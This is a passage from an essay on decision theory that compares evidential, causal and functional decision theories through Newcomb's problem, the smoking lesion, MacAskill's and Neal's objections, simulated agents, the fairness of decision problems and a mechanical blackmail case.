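The $10,000 and $990,000 reflect her 1 percent and 99 percent chances of escaping cancer, and they are the same in both lines because no arrow runs from the function to the cancer. The total for smoking is higher by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

| Theory | Chance of the million if she takes one box / both | Chance of escaping cancer if she refrains / smokes | Advice |
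|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | One box, refrain |
| CDT | The same for both | The same for both | Both boxes, smoke |
| FDT | 0.99 / 0.01 | The same for both | One box, smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the lesion problem, even though their own theory handles it. They object that it requires people to be ignorant of their own desires. They also point out that if the agent lived among followers of EDT, none of them would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of anything.

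One objection to the Newcomb calculation is that a follower of FDT knows she will take one box, so she is nearly certain that the million is there and might as well take the $1,000 too. She would answer that she could take both boxes only if her decision function returned a different output, which the predictor would then have foreseen. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while the predictor's calculation of it stays the same, just as it would be a mistake to imagine one calculator showing 3159 while the sum remains 7336. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

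This answer requires reasoning from a supposition that may be logically impossible. If the function in fact returns "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, and supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians do it informally whenever they ask what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But their rule needs a graph that already contains the right arrows, and they describe how to find these arrows as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. FDT treats the predictor and the lesion differently because its defenders draw an arrow to the predictor but not to the lesion, so they need to be able to say when an arrow to a predictor is justified.

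### The predictor who only knows where she was born

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's decision function. A predictor might fill the boxes by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He might know what the agent did last time, or he might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. Any of these predictors could do better than chance and so create a Newcomb problem. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory (FDT) counts such predictions as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes.

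This would be awkward for a theory whose defenders recommend it because it makes people rich. Against a statistical predictor who is right 80 percent of the time, followers of FDT would take both boxes, as causalists do, and average $201,000, while evidentialists would take one box and average $800,000.

Abram Demski, who read a draft, suggested to MacAskill that FDT could recommend two-boxing against predictors who don't model the agent. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because people drawn to one-boxing don't first ask whether the predictor ran a simulation. He is right about the appeal that comes from the argument from riches. Someone persuaded by that argument has no reason to care about the predictor's method, since one-boxers win the same amount whatever it is. But someone persuaded by the calculators does have a reason to care. Binding herself to one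 box wouldn't help her against a predictor who looks only at her passport, because she would still be English. By that test the passport case is like the lesion case, and Demski's answer is the consistent one. If FDT's defenders accept it, they have to stop citing the argument from riches as support for their theory in general.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change when nothing important has changed. In one case, a physical process, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In another case, a second person examines the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in the opaque box himself. That person is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill doubts that involving a second person in this way could matter so much. If the second person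 is made gradually less intelligent, until he hardly understands what he is doing, FDT's advice must also switch at some point.

A sudden switch in advice can be harmless. EDT's advice switches when R passes 0.5005, but the two options are worth almost the same at that point. MacAskill's example is troubling because R can stay at 0.99 throughout, so FDT would jump from valuing two-boxing $1,000 higher to valuing one-boxing $979,000 higher.

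A defender could soften the jump by letting the agent be unsure whether the predictor's method computes her decision function. If d is her probability that it does, one-boxing is better by d × $979,000 − (1 − d) × $1,000, which is positive whenever d is more than about 1 in 980. The advice now changes at the point where the two options have equal expected value, as it does under EDT. But even a very slight suspicion of being modelled is then enough to favour one-boxing, so in practice she would take one box against almost any predictor whose method she didn't know. The change also doesn't help if there is no fact about whether the predictor computes her function, since then she has nothing to be unsure about.

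### Are two processes running the same function?

MacAskill thinks there is no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever an ordinary one shows it. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or the minus sign may mean "positive" in that country, in which case it is computing the same sums in a different notation. Nothing in the machine determines which, so whether it runs the same algorithm as an ordinary calculator depends on how someone chooses to interpret its outputs. If that is true of calculators, it is also true of a predictor's simulation, and FDT's advice then depends on an arbitrary choice.

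Philosophers have tried to say when a physical process performs a given computation. But MacAskill says that on most of their accounts, each process performs a great many computations at once. Some part of the American economy might by accident have the same structure as the agent's decision function. If so, when she imagines the function returning a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy.

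The calculator example proves less than it seems to, because the two machines' outputs stand in a fixed relation whichever interpretation one prefers, and anyone who knows the relation can work out one display from the other. A defender of FDT could say that this relation is all the agent needs to know about her predictor. The accidental match with the economy is harder to dismiss, because it is also a fixed relation. To rule it out, the defender needs a reason to count some relations and ignore others. Saying that the predictor made his model to match the agent would appeal to a fact about causes, and two calculators at opposite ends of the universe were supposed to depend on the same sum without any common cause.

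A reader who commented on MacAskill's draft replied that "FDT" had always been a deliberately vague umbrella term, and that indeterminacy is a problem for other theories too. EDT, for instance, has trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own acts. The reader preferred to defend a relative of FDT, updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates a whole policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything. This makes UDT precise when an ordinary probability distribution describes the predictor, but UDT doesn't specify which distribution is correct when the agent is unsure what a calculation will return.

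In a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz criticises FDT using a case with no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He also has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz finds this absurd because the man already exists, and nothing he decides can change that. He adds that in this case followers of FDT have worse lives than followers of CDT.

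The last point isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because a man whose father had followed CDT in the same position would probably not have been born to enjoy his freedom. But Schwarz's main objection still stands, and it shows that FDT's verdicts don't depend on anything special about prediction. The father made no forecast and offered no reward, yet FDT requires the son to make himself miserable merely because his father computed the same function.

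### A bomb and a mistaken simulation

The father's choice is hidden from the agent, but in a case from MacAskill the agent can see exactly what each option will bring. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of her to find out which she would take. If he expected her to take Right, he put a bomb in Left, and if he expected her to take Left, he put nothing there. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and he left a note saying that he expected her to take Right.

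According to MacAskill, FDT recommends that the agent take Left. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. He objects that she can see the bomb. He thinks that when an agent knows for certain the outcome of every option, any acceptable theory must tell her to take the best one.

Defenders of UDT accept the recommendation and deny that it is bizarre. They think a decision problem should specify how people come to be in it, and that a policy should be judged by how it does across everyone who faces the problem. An agent who would take Right in front of a bomb loses $100 nearly every time, while one who would take Left loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion, when she dies. Judged in advance, the second policy is better unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. The calculation is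 correct as a comparison made in advance, but MacAskill's agent has already seen that she is in the exceptional case, and the calculation gives the other cases as much weight as if she hadn't.

Another reader noticed that we aren't told what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Under UDT, she can then take Right, because the predictor never tested what she does when she sees a bomb. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulation also sees a bomb. But then an agent who sees a bomb has some reason to wonder whether she is the simulation.

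### Newcomb's problem without science fiction

Neal, writing in August 2026, also thinks the method matters, but he defends CDT. He believes the debate has lasted so long because nobody describes the predictor concretely enough for people to apply common sense to it. Ahmed had called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal sets out to show that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage it with present-day methods.

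His predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, how tall they are and how large their brains are. The predictor needs to know how common each category is and what share of its members take one box. Suppose 80 percent of people belong to a group in which only 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. If he predicts the majority choice in each group, he is correct for 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, he has to randomise. If he predicts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9 percent of the large one, he is correct for about 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers, which is far above 0.5005.

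To find out how each group really chooses, he must put people in front of boxes and convince them that they face a predictor with a given reliability, which is a lie at this stage. If their choices are too hard to predict for the claim to be true, he starts again with new participants and a lower figure. Once he finds a figure that matches how predictable people's choices are, he can tell later participants the truth.

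There is some evidence that people's choices could be predicted from their earlier answers. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that an MIT program had predicted their choice this way. They said that 92 percent of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of people who took both. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. Of the 40, 65 percent took only the second box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have predicted about 70 percent of the choices correctly. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, since they used the same 40 people to choose the rule and to test it.

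A real participant may also know something about herself that makes R the wrong figure for her. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show contestant who is a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked about nothing else. If she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she knows before deciding that the opaque box is empty, and EDT will recommend taking both.

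Much of Neal's paper is about when a participant's private knowledge leaves the problem intact. If she doesn't know her category, she also thinks the prediction is right with probability R. If she knows her category but not how its members choose, her probability may differ from R. With two categories of equal size and an R of 0.7, it stays at 0.7. If one category contains 80 percent of people, it is 0.717 for someone in the larger category and 0.631 for someone in the smaller. In his most lopsided example, a participant with strong prior opinions about how people in her small category behave thinks the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. Even then, the expectation is $769,000 for taking one box and $714,000 for taking both, so EDT and CDT still disagree.

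Neal admits that these models are much simpler than a real person's knowledge of herself. But he needs only a case that people can imagine without invoking magic, and he has one. The case also involves no model of anyone's reasoning, which makes it a realistic version of MacAskill's Scots and English example.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing in steps, starting with the smoking lesion. An evidentialist can usually escape that problem with the tickle defence, as in Solomon's case, so Neal changes the story to make everyone's desire to smoke equally strong. Long ago, people came to believe that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. The correlation didn't exist then, but some people gave up smoking while others didn't. Later research found that the correlation now exists and that smoking still isn't the cause. The lesion must therefore influence which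 rule people use to decide. A craving no longer reveals who has the lesion, and Neal thinks one should still clearly smoke.

He then introduces an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, he fills every opaque box, and otherwise he fills none. Suppose that the population is the adults of Toronto, and that participants know the majority to be 80 percent but don't know which way it goes. Someone who thinks of herself as a typical Torontonian, and who starts out with no idea which choice is more popular, should treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, her probability that most people do is

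(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So EDT recommends taking one box, for the usual reason. But two-boxers in Toronto always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers there, since everyone's opaque box has the same contents. One-boxers therefore can't taunt two-boxers for being poorer, even though one-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor.

An evidentialist can get the taunt back by imagining two cities of 1,000 people each:

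| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| City where 80 percent take one box | 800 people get $1,000,000 | 200 people get $1,001,000 |
| City where 80 percent take both | 200 people get nothing | 800 people get $1,000 |
| Average over both cities | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Those are also the averages for a personal predictor with an R of 0.8, but only one of the two cities exists. In the standard problem, an evidentialist can compare actual rich one-boxers with actual poor two-boxers, whereas in Toronto she has to compare actual people with people in a city that might have existed. Someone who takes one box there gives up $1,000 to feel more confident about how her neighbours think. This is a good argument against EDT that doesn't rely on a theory of counterfactuals. It is less clearly an argument about the standard problem, because a one-boxer who cares about actual winnings can take both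 boxes in Toronto and only one when the predictor has studied her.

To close that gap, Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. They differ in diet, church and reading, and some of these differences correlate with how they choose. The predictor may use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and his predictions achieve an R of 0.8. If a participant knew exactly how he made his forecast and which influences connected it with her choice, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as she sees that she should smoke. Since she should take both boxes on every possible account of the influences, she should also do so when she doesn't know which account is true. Neal suspects that one-boxing is a kind of "quasi-magical thinking" that arises because there are too many real influences to picture.

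An evidentialist will refuse the last step. Neal cites a version by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene explains people's choices and a test reveals who has it. Anyone who learned her result would take both boxes, whatever it was, so Pollock concludes that she should take both without the test. Ahmed answered that her choice is a sign of what the box contains before the test but not after it, so different acts can be rational at different times. Neal finds this implausible in the lesion case, but he doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

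But he may not disagree with FDT here. If Demski is right about how to apply it, FDT also recommends taking both boxes in the Norwegian and Italian town, because bowling scores don't compute anyone's decision.

### Could she be the simulation?

Neal believes that statistics can give a predictor only limited accuracy, because using the fine detail of a particular brain would require knowing how brains work. He argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only by simulating the participant's thoughts. He combines this with functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a system does, not what it is made of. On that view, an accurate simulation is conscious, and its experience of standing in front of two boxes is just like the real person's, so the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. In that situation, he says, even CDT recommends taking one box.

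The calculation is simple if the predictor runs one simulation and does whatever it indicates. Let s be the agent's probability that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box, whatever the real person goes on to do. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

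At s = 1/2 this is $499,500, and it is positive whenever s is greater than 1/1,001. The calculation does not involve evidence or R. She takes one box because she may be able to cause the million to be there.

That is also why the result doesn't support one-boxing in the ordinary problem. In a Newcomb problem the choice can't affect the prediction, but here, for all she knows, her choice *is* the prediction. Neal anticipates the complaint that the case breaks the rules of a Newcomb problem. It hardly matters to causalists whether it does, because they never denied that one should take only one box when doing so might fill it.

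But the step from simulation to one-boxing requires an assumption beyond functionalism about consciousness. The simulation presumably stops when it has chosen, and the million goes to somebody else, or at least to another copy. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem say that participants care only about the money they obtain, and have no wish to affect what other participants receive. Someone who cares only about herself, in the narrow sense of whoever is now thinking, should reason that if she is the simulation then nothing she does will pay her, and if she is real then she should take both boxes. The simulation has a reason to one-box only if it cares about the real person's money as if it were its own. It wouldn't be odd to care that way about someone with all of one's memories, but functionalism doesn't imply that the simulation does.

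It is also doubtful that near-perfect prediction requires a conscious simulation. A chess player can often foresee an opponent's next move without reproducing what it is like to be the opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor whose model is a set of notes on scratch paper, and few people would worry that they might be the notes. If such a model could be accurate enough, it would fall between Neal's categories and his simulation, and the theories would divide like this:

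| Predictor's method | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about similar people | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes, if Demski is right |
| A model of her reasoning that isn't conscious | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| A single conscious simulation | One box | One box, if she cares about the real person's winnings | One box |

CDT and FDT disagree only in the middle row. Neal's argument that CDT always gives the right answer leaves out that row because he thinks no very accurate predictor could belong there. His reason is a claim about what brains and computers can do that nobody has tested yet.

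Even with conscious simulations, CDT's advice depends on how many the predictor runs, which seems irrelevant. Suppose the predictor runs three exact simulations, in case one fails, and goes with the majority. All three will make the same choice. If the agent is one of the simulations, CDT requires her to hold the other two's choices fixed, and since those two agree, her own choice can't change the result. If she is the real person, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. CDT therefore again recommends taking both boxes, and because all three simulations reason this way, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

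Neal considers several simulations only where each is somewhat unreliable, and finds that a participant may then do best to choose at random. Unreliable simulations sometimes disagree, so a single choice can tip the majority. If the predictor instead runs several exact simulations, they always agree and no single choice can change the majority, so a causalist takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. FDT recommends taking one box whether there is one simulation or three, since every simulation gives the same output as the participant's own decision function.

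## Which decision problems are fair tests of a decision theory?

Supporters of FDT will count the three simulations as a win, since agents who follow it leave with $1,000,000 and causalists leave with $1,000. A causalist will answer that the game was unfair. People who call Newcomb's problem unfair may be making any of three complaints.

Newcomb problems can be called unfair in three ways. First, if we can't learn from the winnings which theory gives better advice, the game is a bad test, like a race in which only one runner has to go uphill. Second, on the opportunity defence, two-boxers never had the chance that one-boxers had, because they usually face an empty box. The third complaint is about whether people deserve to gain or lose money for something they haven't yet done.

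A game can pass one of these standards and fail another. Two people who each hold one lottery ticket have equal opportunities, but the draw doesn't test their judgement. A race for a stolen trophy may show who runs faster, though nobody deserves to keep the trophy.

### Punishment before the offence

Yudkowsky thinks Newcomb's problem is a reasonable test, but he admits that there is "a scent of justice" about holding agents accountable only for what they have actually done. Philosophers have discussed this idea in debates about criminal punishment. In 1992 Christopher New considered a driver who will certainly speed tomorrow and whom the police can fine only today. New thought that we are usually reluctant to punish people in advance because we aren't sure what they will do, and that if we were sure, the timing alone would make no moral difference. Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that the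 driver is still innocent, and that respecting him means leaving him the chance to change his mind, however sure we are that he won't. Smilansky later argued that people who believe we can be responsible for our actions in a deterministic world will find it hard to explain what is wrong with punishing in advance.

The debate between New and Smilansky doesn't settle whether Newcomb's problem is a good test of decision theories. They agree that speeding is an offence and disagree about when the police may punish it. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake at all. If New is right, a predictor is allowed to respond to mistakes before people make them, but we still don't know which choice is the mistake. Even if Smilansky is right and the predictor may be treating people badly, the problem could still show who chooses well.

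### The case for calling Newcomb's problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly interested in the comparison between theories. As mentioned earlier, they informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. Their argument that Newcomb's problem is fair goes roughly like this:

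1. Agents have no say in which decision procedure they use, so a game that pays them for their procedure is unfair.
2. Agents do have a say in how they act, so a game that pays them for their acts, or for accurate predictions of their acts, is fair.
3. Newcomb's predictor responds only to his prediction of the act.
4. So the game is fair. The predictor punishes two-boxers, and he doesn't punish rational agents as such.

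The least controversial requirement for a fair test is that the agents have accurate beliefs. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a theory on agents with false beliefs to blaming a flu treatment because it didn't help patients who wrongly thought they had flu. He also points out that Nozick's original story describes only the agent's confidence in the predictor. We can't infer who gets rich unless that confidence is justified, so anyone who says that one-boxers end up richer is already assuming accurate beliefs.

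Greene also defends step 3. He calls a problem "theory-extensional" if the conditions for reward make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and he counts Newcomb's problem as one. To see why, suppose a causalist has promised her sister to leave the $1,000 behind, and would rather lose $1,000 than break her promise. Under CDT, she should then take one box. Newcomb's predictor expects this and gives her the million, whereas a predictor who disliked causalists would give her nothing. So the two predictors follow different rules, even though they usually withhold money from the same people.

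But step 3 isn't true of every predictor who can create a Newcomb problem. In MacAskill's example, the predictor fills boxes for Scots and leaves them empty for the English, so an Englishwoman who takes one box gets nothing. Her winnings depend on her nationality, which makes the problem unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, however high R is. FDT's followers may end up poorer than evidentialists against such a predictor, but the definition, conveniently for Yudkowsky and Soares, keeps this from counting against FDT. The definition has a separate rationale, so the exclusion isn't ad hoc. It does mean that Newcomb's problem is fair with only some predictors.

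Nozick's own predictor fails for a different reason. He won't pay people he expects to toss a coin, so Yudkowsky replaces him with a predictor who is equally reliable however people reach their choices.

### If the procedure fixes the act

The hardest objection is to steps 1 and 2 taken together. Yudkowsky and Soares use the name Carl for an agent who strictly follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem, Carl's procedure and beliefs determine that he will take both boxes. He can't take one box while following CDT, and by step 1 he has no say in whether he follows it. So it seems that he has no say in what he does either, and that punishing him for his act is as unfair as punishing him for his procedure.

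Yudkowsky and Soares discuss control when they answer the charge that followers of FDT are deluded in thinking they can control a mathematical function. They reply that a causalist in a deterministic world is no better off, since he can really perform only one act, yet CDT requires him to compare several. This answers the charge of delusion well. However, it doesn't explain why an agent has a say in his act but not in his procedure, which their argument about fairness requires.

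A better answer is that the objection would also rule out problems that are fair. Someone whose procedure is never to pick fruit can't collect the farmer's $100 for picking apples, but that doesn't make the farmer unfair. Having a say in an act must therefore mean something weaker than being able to act against one's own procedure. Perhaps the act must come from the agent's own thinking about the problem, so that she might act differently if the payoffs were different. Carl has a say in this sense, because he would leave the second box behind if taking it cost him a dollar instead of gaining him $1,000.

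A causalist can accept this and still complain. Carl's procedure responds to what his acts would cause, so he can respond to the farmer's offer, but he can't affect whether the million is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares will say that this is the flaw in his procedure. But their argument then depends on the original dispute about which consequences an agent should consider, so it can't independently show that Carl has no grounds for complaint.

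The objection is much weaker if we ask only whether the game compares theories fairly. A car can't help having an inefficient engine, but a fuel test is fair as long as the result depends on the fuel burned and not on the car's brand. Similarly, we can learn something about Carl's procedure from his act because the procedure fixes the act.

Greene thinks the dispute comes from disagreement about what to test. An experimenter who varies the act and holds the prediction fixed will find that taking both boxes adds $1,000. One who varies the agent's decision theory, and lets the predictor examine each agent, will find that agents whose theories recommend taking one box earn far more money. Both experiments are well designed. But a causalist who wants to know what an act achieves has no reason to accept the second experiment as a test of that, even if the game is called fair.

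### Alphabetical order and other favouritism

Causalists can compare one-boxers' riches to the success of someone who always picks the alphabetically first option in a game that favours this rule. Whether the comparison works depends on whether the game rewards the predicted choice or the rule behind it. Suppose people can press an amber button or a blue one, and pressing the blue one pays $1. If a predictor gives $100 to anyone he expects to press amber, for whatever reason, the game is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. If he pays only people who choose by alphabetical order, someone who presses amber for any other reason gets nothing.

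Yudkowsky describes a similar predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves the opaque box empty for them whatever they do. Nobody then has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so everyone takes both boxes. The followers of Q make the same choice as the others but end up poorer, which means the game can't test how well they choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation only when there are independent reasons to think the winning theory irrational. The alphabetical rule does badly in almost every other problem, and they think EDT does badly in the lesion problem. They deny that similar evidence exists against FDT. MacAskill would offer his bomb case as evidence, so this reply will convince only people who already accept FDT's advice in that case.

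A less partisan way to look for favouritism is to reverse the reward. The forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that for every trickster who gives $1,000,000 to followers of CDT, one can imagine another who gives it to followers of FDT. If the two games count equally, they cancel out. Newcomb's problem doesn't cancel out in this way. Suppose that a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time fills the opaque box for people he expects to take both boxes. Everyone then takes both:

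| The million goes to people who, the predictor thinks, | Followers of FDT receive | Followers of CDT receive |
|---|---|---|
| will take one box | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average |
| will take both boxes | $991,000 on average | $991,000 on average |
| follow FDT (he is never wrong) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| follow CDT (he is never wrong) | $0 | $1,000,000 |

If people are rewarded for following a particular theory, reversing the reward reverses who wins. Reversing the reward in Newcomb's problem only makes followers of FDT change their choice, and causalists don't come out ahead in either version. This is good evidence that the predictor isn't simply favouring FDT's followers. It doesn't show that they choose rationally in the original game, since Carl can still say that he took all the money there was. But he should stop comparing Newcomb's predictor to someone who hates causalists.

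The symmetry argument relies on giving patrons of CDT and patrons of FDT equal weight, which nothing guarantees. Someone who expected to meet many more patrons of CDT than of FDT would have a good financial reason to adopt CDT, but this wouldn't be evidence that CDT gives better advice about any particular choice.

### Choices in a different problem

The words "in that problem" exclude the mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Excluding her seems right if the recipient is deciding something else today. It is less clearly right if the recipient will also face Newcomb's problem, because the two games could then count as one larger problem.

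Suppose the agent knows about both the mind reader and Newcomb's predictor, and each is right 99 percent of the time. If she takes one box, she can expect $990,000 from the predictor and $10,000 from the mind reader, or $1,000,000 in all. If she takes both, she can expect $10,000 from the predictor, $990,000 from the mind reader and the sure $1,000, or $1,001,000 in all. A follower of FDT therefore takes both boxes and is not at a disadvantage. The mind reader puts her at a disadvantage only if she doesn't know about the mind reader's payment when she chooses.

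*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a similar game, called Newcomb's Revenge, to defend FDT. Its predictor simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem and pays for two-boxing in the simulation. FDT loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes she is facing the ordinary problem. The post considers problems that rely on such deception unfair, and describes a reversed version, Newcomb's Apology, in which the same deception makes CDT lose.

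A reader objected that a simulated agent who knows she is in the Revenge game is no longer a guide to what the real agent would do in the ordinary one. The author replied that she needn't know which game she is in, as long as she has accurate probabilities for the possibilities. But this has a strange consequence. Suppose an agent might be in either an ordinary Newcomb problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000 or a Revenge game with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. If she cares equally about both games, the author points out, FDT tells her to take both boxes even when she is in the ordinary one. We then can't say what FDT recommends in a problem without knowing which other problems the agent might be in. "Behaviour in that problem" is therefore less precise than it sounds, because it depends on a way of counting problems that Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide.

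### Acting like Fiona

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a difficulty for their own definition. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent who follows FDT to the letter, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, but Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win.

Suppose the choice is between a left and a right button, and the copy presses left. Carl can avoid the punishment by pressing right. But if Fiona presses right, her copy will have pressed right too, and she is still punished. The rule seems to meet the definition, since it refers only to what people do and is worded the same for everyone, but Fiona can't win by choosing well because neither button is safe for her. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million.

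Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with how Carl would do if he had to act differently from a copy of himself. That seems fair, but Carl would lose too, and we would learn nothing about either theory from the comparison. They admit they have no general method for turning a game that is unfair to one theory into a matching game that is unfair to another.

One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that Newcomb's predictor punishes people for picking the causally most useful option, and so punishes followers of CDT in particular. On this view, the rule of the game is "don't act like Carl", who follows CDT. In the standard problem, this rule favours the same act as "take one box", but the two rules differ if taking the second box costs a dollar. Carl then takes one box, so a predictor who rewards one-boxing will give him the million, while a predictor who rewards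 people for not acting like Carl won't. Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing. But an experimenter who looked only at the standard game couldn't tell which rule the predictor was following, so whether a problem is fair depends partly on what the predictor would do if the payoffs were different.

### What the agent can see or work out

When both boxes are transparent, an agent who would also take the $1,000 on seeing a million usually sees an empty box. She loses the million because of what she would have done in a situation she isn't in. The game is unfair to her if "behaviour" means only what she actually does, but fair if it includes how she would respond to things she might have seen. Agents who follow FDT win it.

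An agent may also learn what is in the opaque box without seeing inside, if she can predict her predictor. Suppose she works out his forecast before choosing, then takes both boxes because the contents are already settled. A predictor who understands this way of thinking can foresee her choice without repeating all her calculations, so he leaves the opaque box empty. Someone who was worse at predicting him, and just took the opaque box, would have got the million.

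The game seems to meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, yet an agent loses by being clever. She could avoid the loss by taking one box whatever she calculated. Whether FDT recommends this depends on whether, after working out the forecast, she still treats it as depending on her decision function. That again depends on which arrows belong in her graph.

The post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simpler example. Two players, A and B, each name a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives that many dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. B predicts A perfectly, and A knows this. If A names 9, B's best reply is 1, so B gets $1 and A gets $9, even though B is the better predictor. The post describes it as unsatisfactory that predictive power can harm an agent. But A and B aren't facing the same problem, because only B has to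 respond to a number she already knows. A fair comparison between their theories would have them switch roles.

### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called mechanical blackmail, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, to show FDT doing better than both its rivals. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Starting the program also sends the agent a letter.

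Once the letter arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails their followers. FDT recommends refusing. If the blackmailer never makes a mistake, she doesn't blackmail people who would refuse, so they lose nothing.

Now suppose that she sometimes expects payment from people who would refuse, and call the probability of this error e. Someone who pays always receives a letter and loses $1,000. Someone who refuses receives one with probability e, and so loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is the cheaper policy when

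e × $1,000,000 < $1,000

or when e is below 0.001, which is 0.1 percent.

| Blackmailer's error rate | Average loss for people who pay | Average loss for people who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses when the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09 percent and pays when it is "0.011%". The second figure appears to be a slip for 0.11 percent, since refusing has a much lower expected cost than paying at 0.011 percent. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Here, refusing has ten times the expected cost of paying even if the blackmailer is right about 99 percent of refusers.

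Suppose 10,000 people would refuse to pay and the error rate is 0.09 percent. The blackmailer leaves 9,991 of them alone but sends letters to the other nine, who refuse and lose $1,000,000 each. Has the game treated those nine fairly? The blackmailer has wronged them, but she wrongs everyone who gets a letter, so that doesn't help compare theories. They also can't use the opportunity defence, since each could have saved $999,000 by paying.

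The game looks like a fair comparison between theories if we average over everyone who faces the blackmailer, since all refusers run the same risk of a mistaken letter. If we compare only people who are holding letters, those who refuse lose a thousand times as much as those who pay. The same choice between comparisons arose when we considered grouping people by the contents of their boxes, but this time FDT's followers have to explain why they end up with less money.

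Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares's standard as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. That standard favours refusal before anyone knows who will get a letter, but it's hard to see how refusing is good for the nine, who already knew they were unlucky when they refused. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* is more sympathetic, allowing that an act certain to be bad for someone might still be rational if it belongs to a plan that was worth adopting. If so, fairness doesn't explain why the act is rational.

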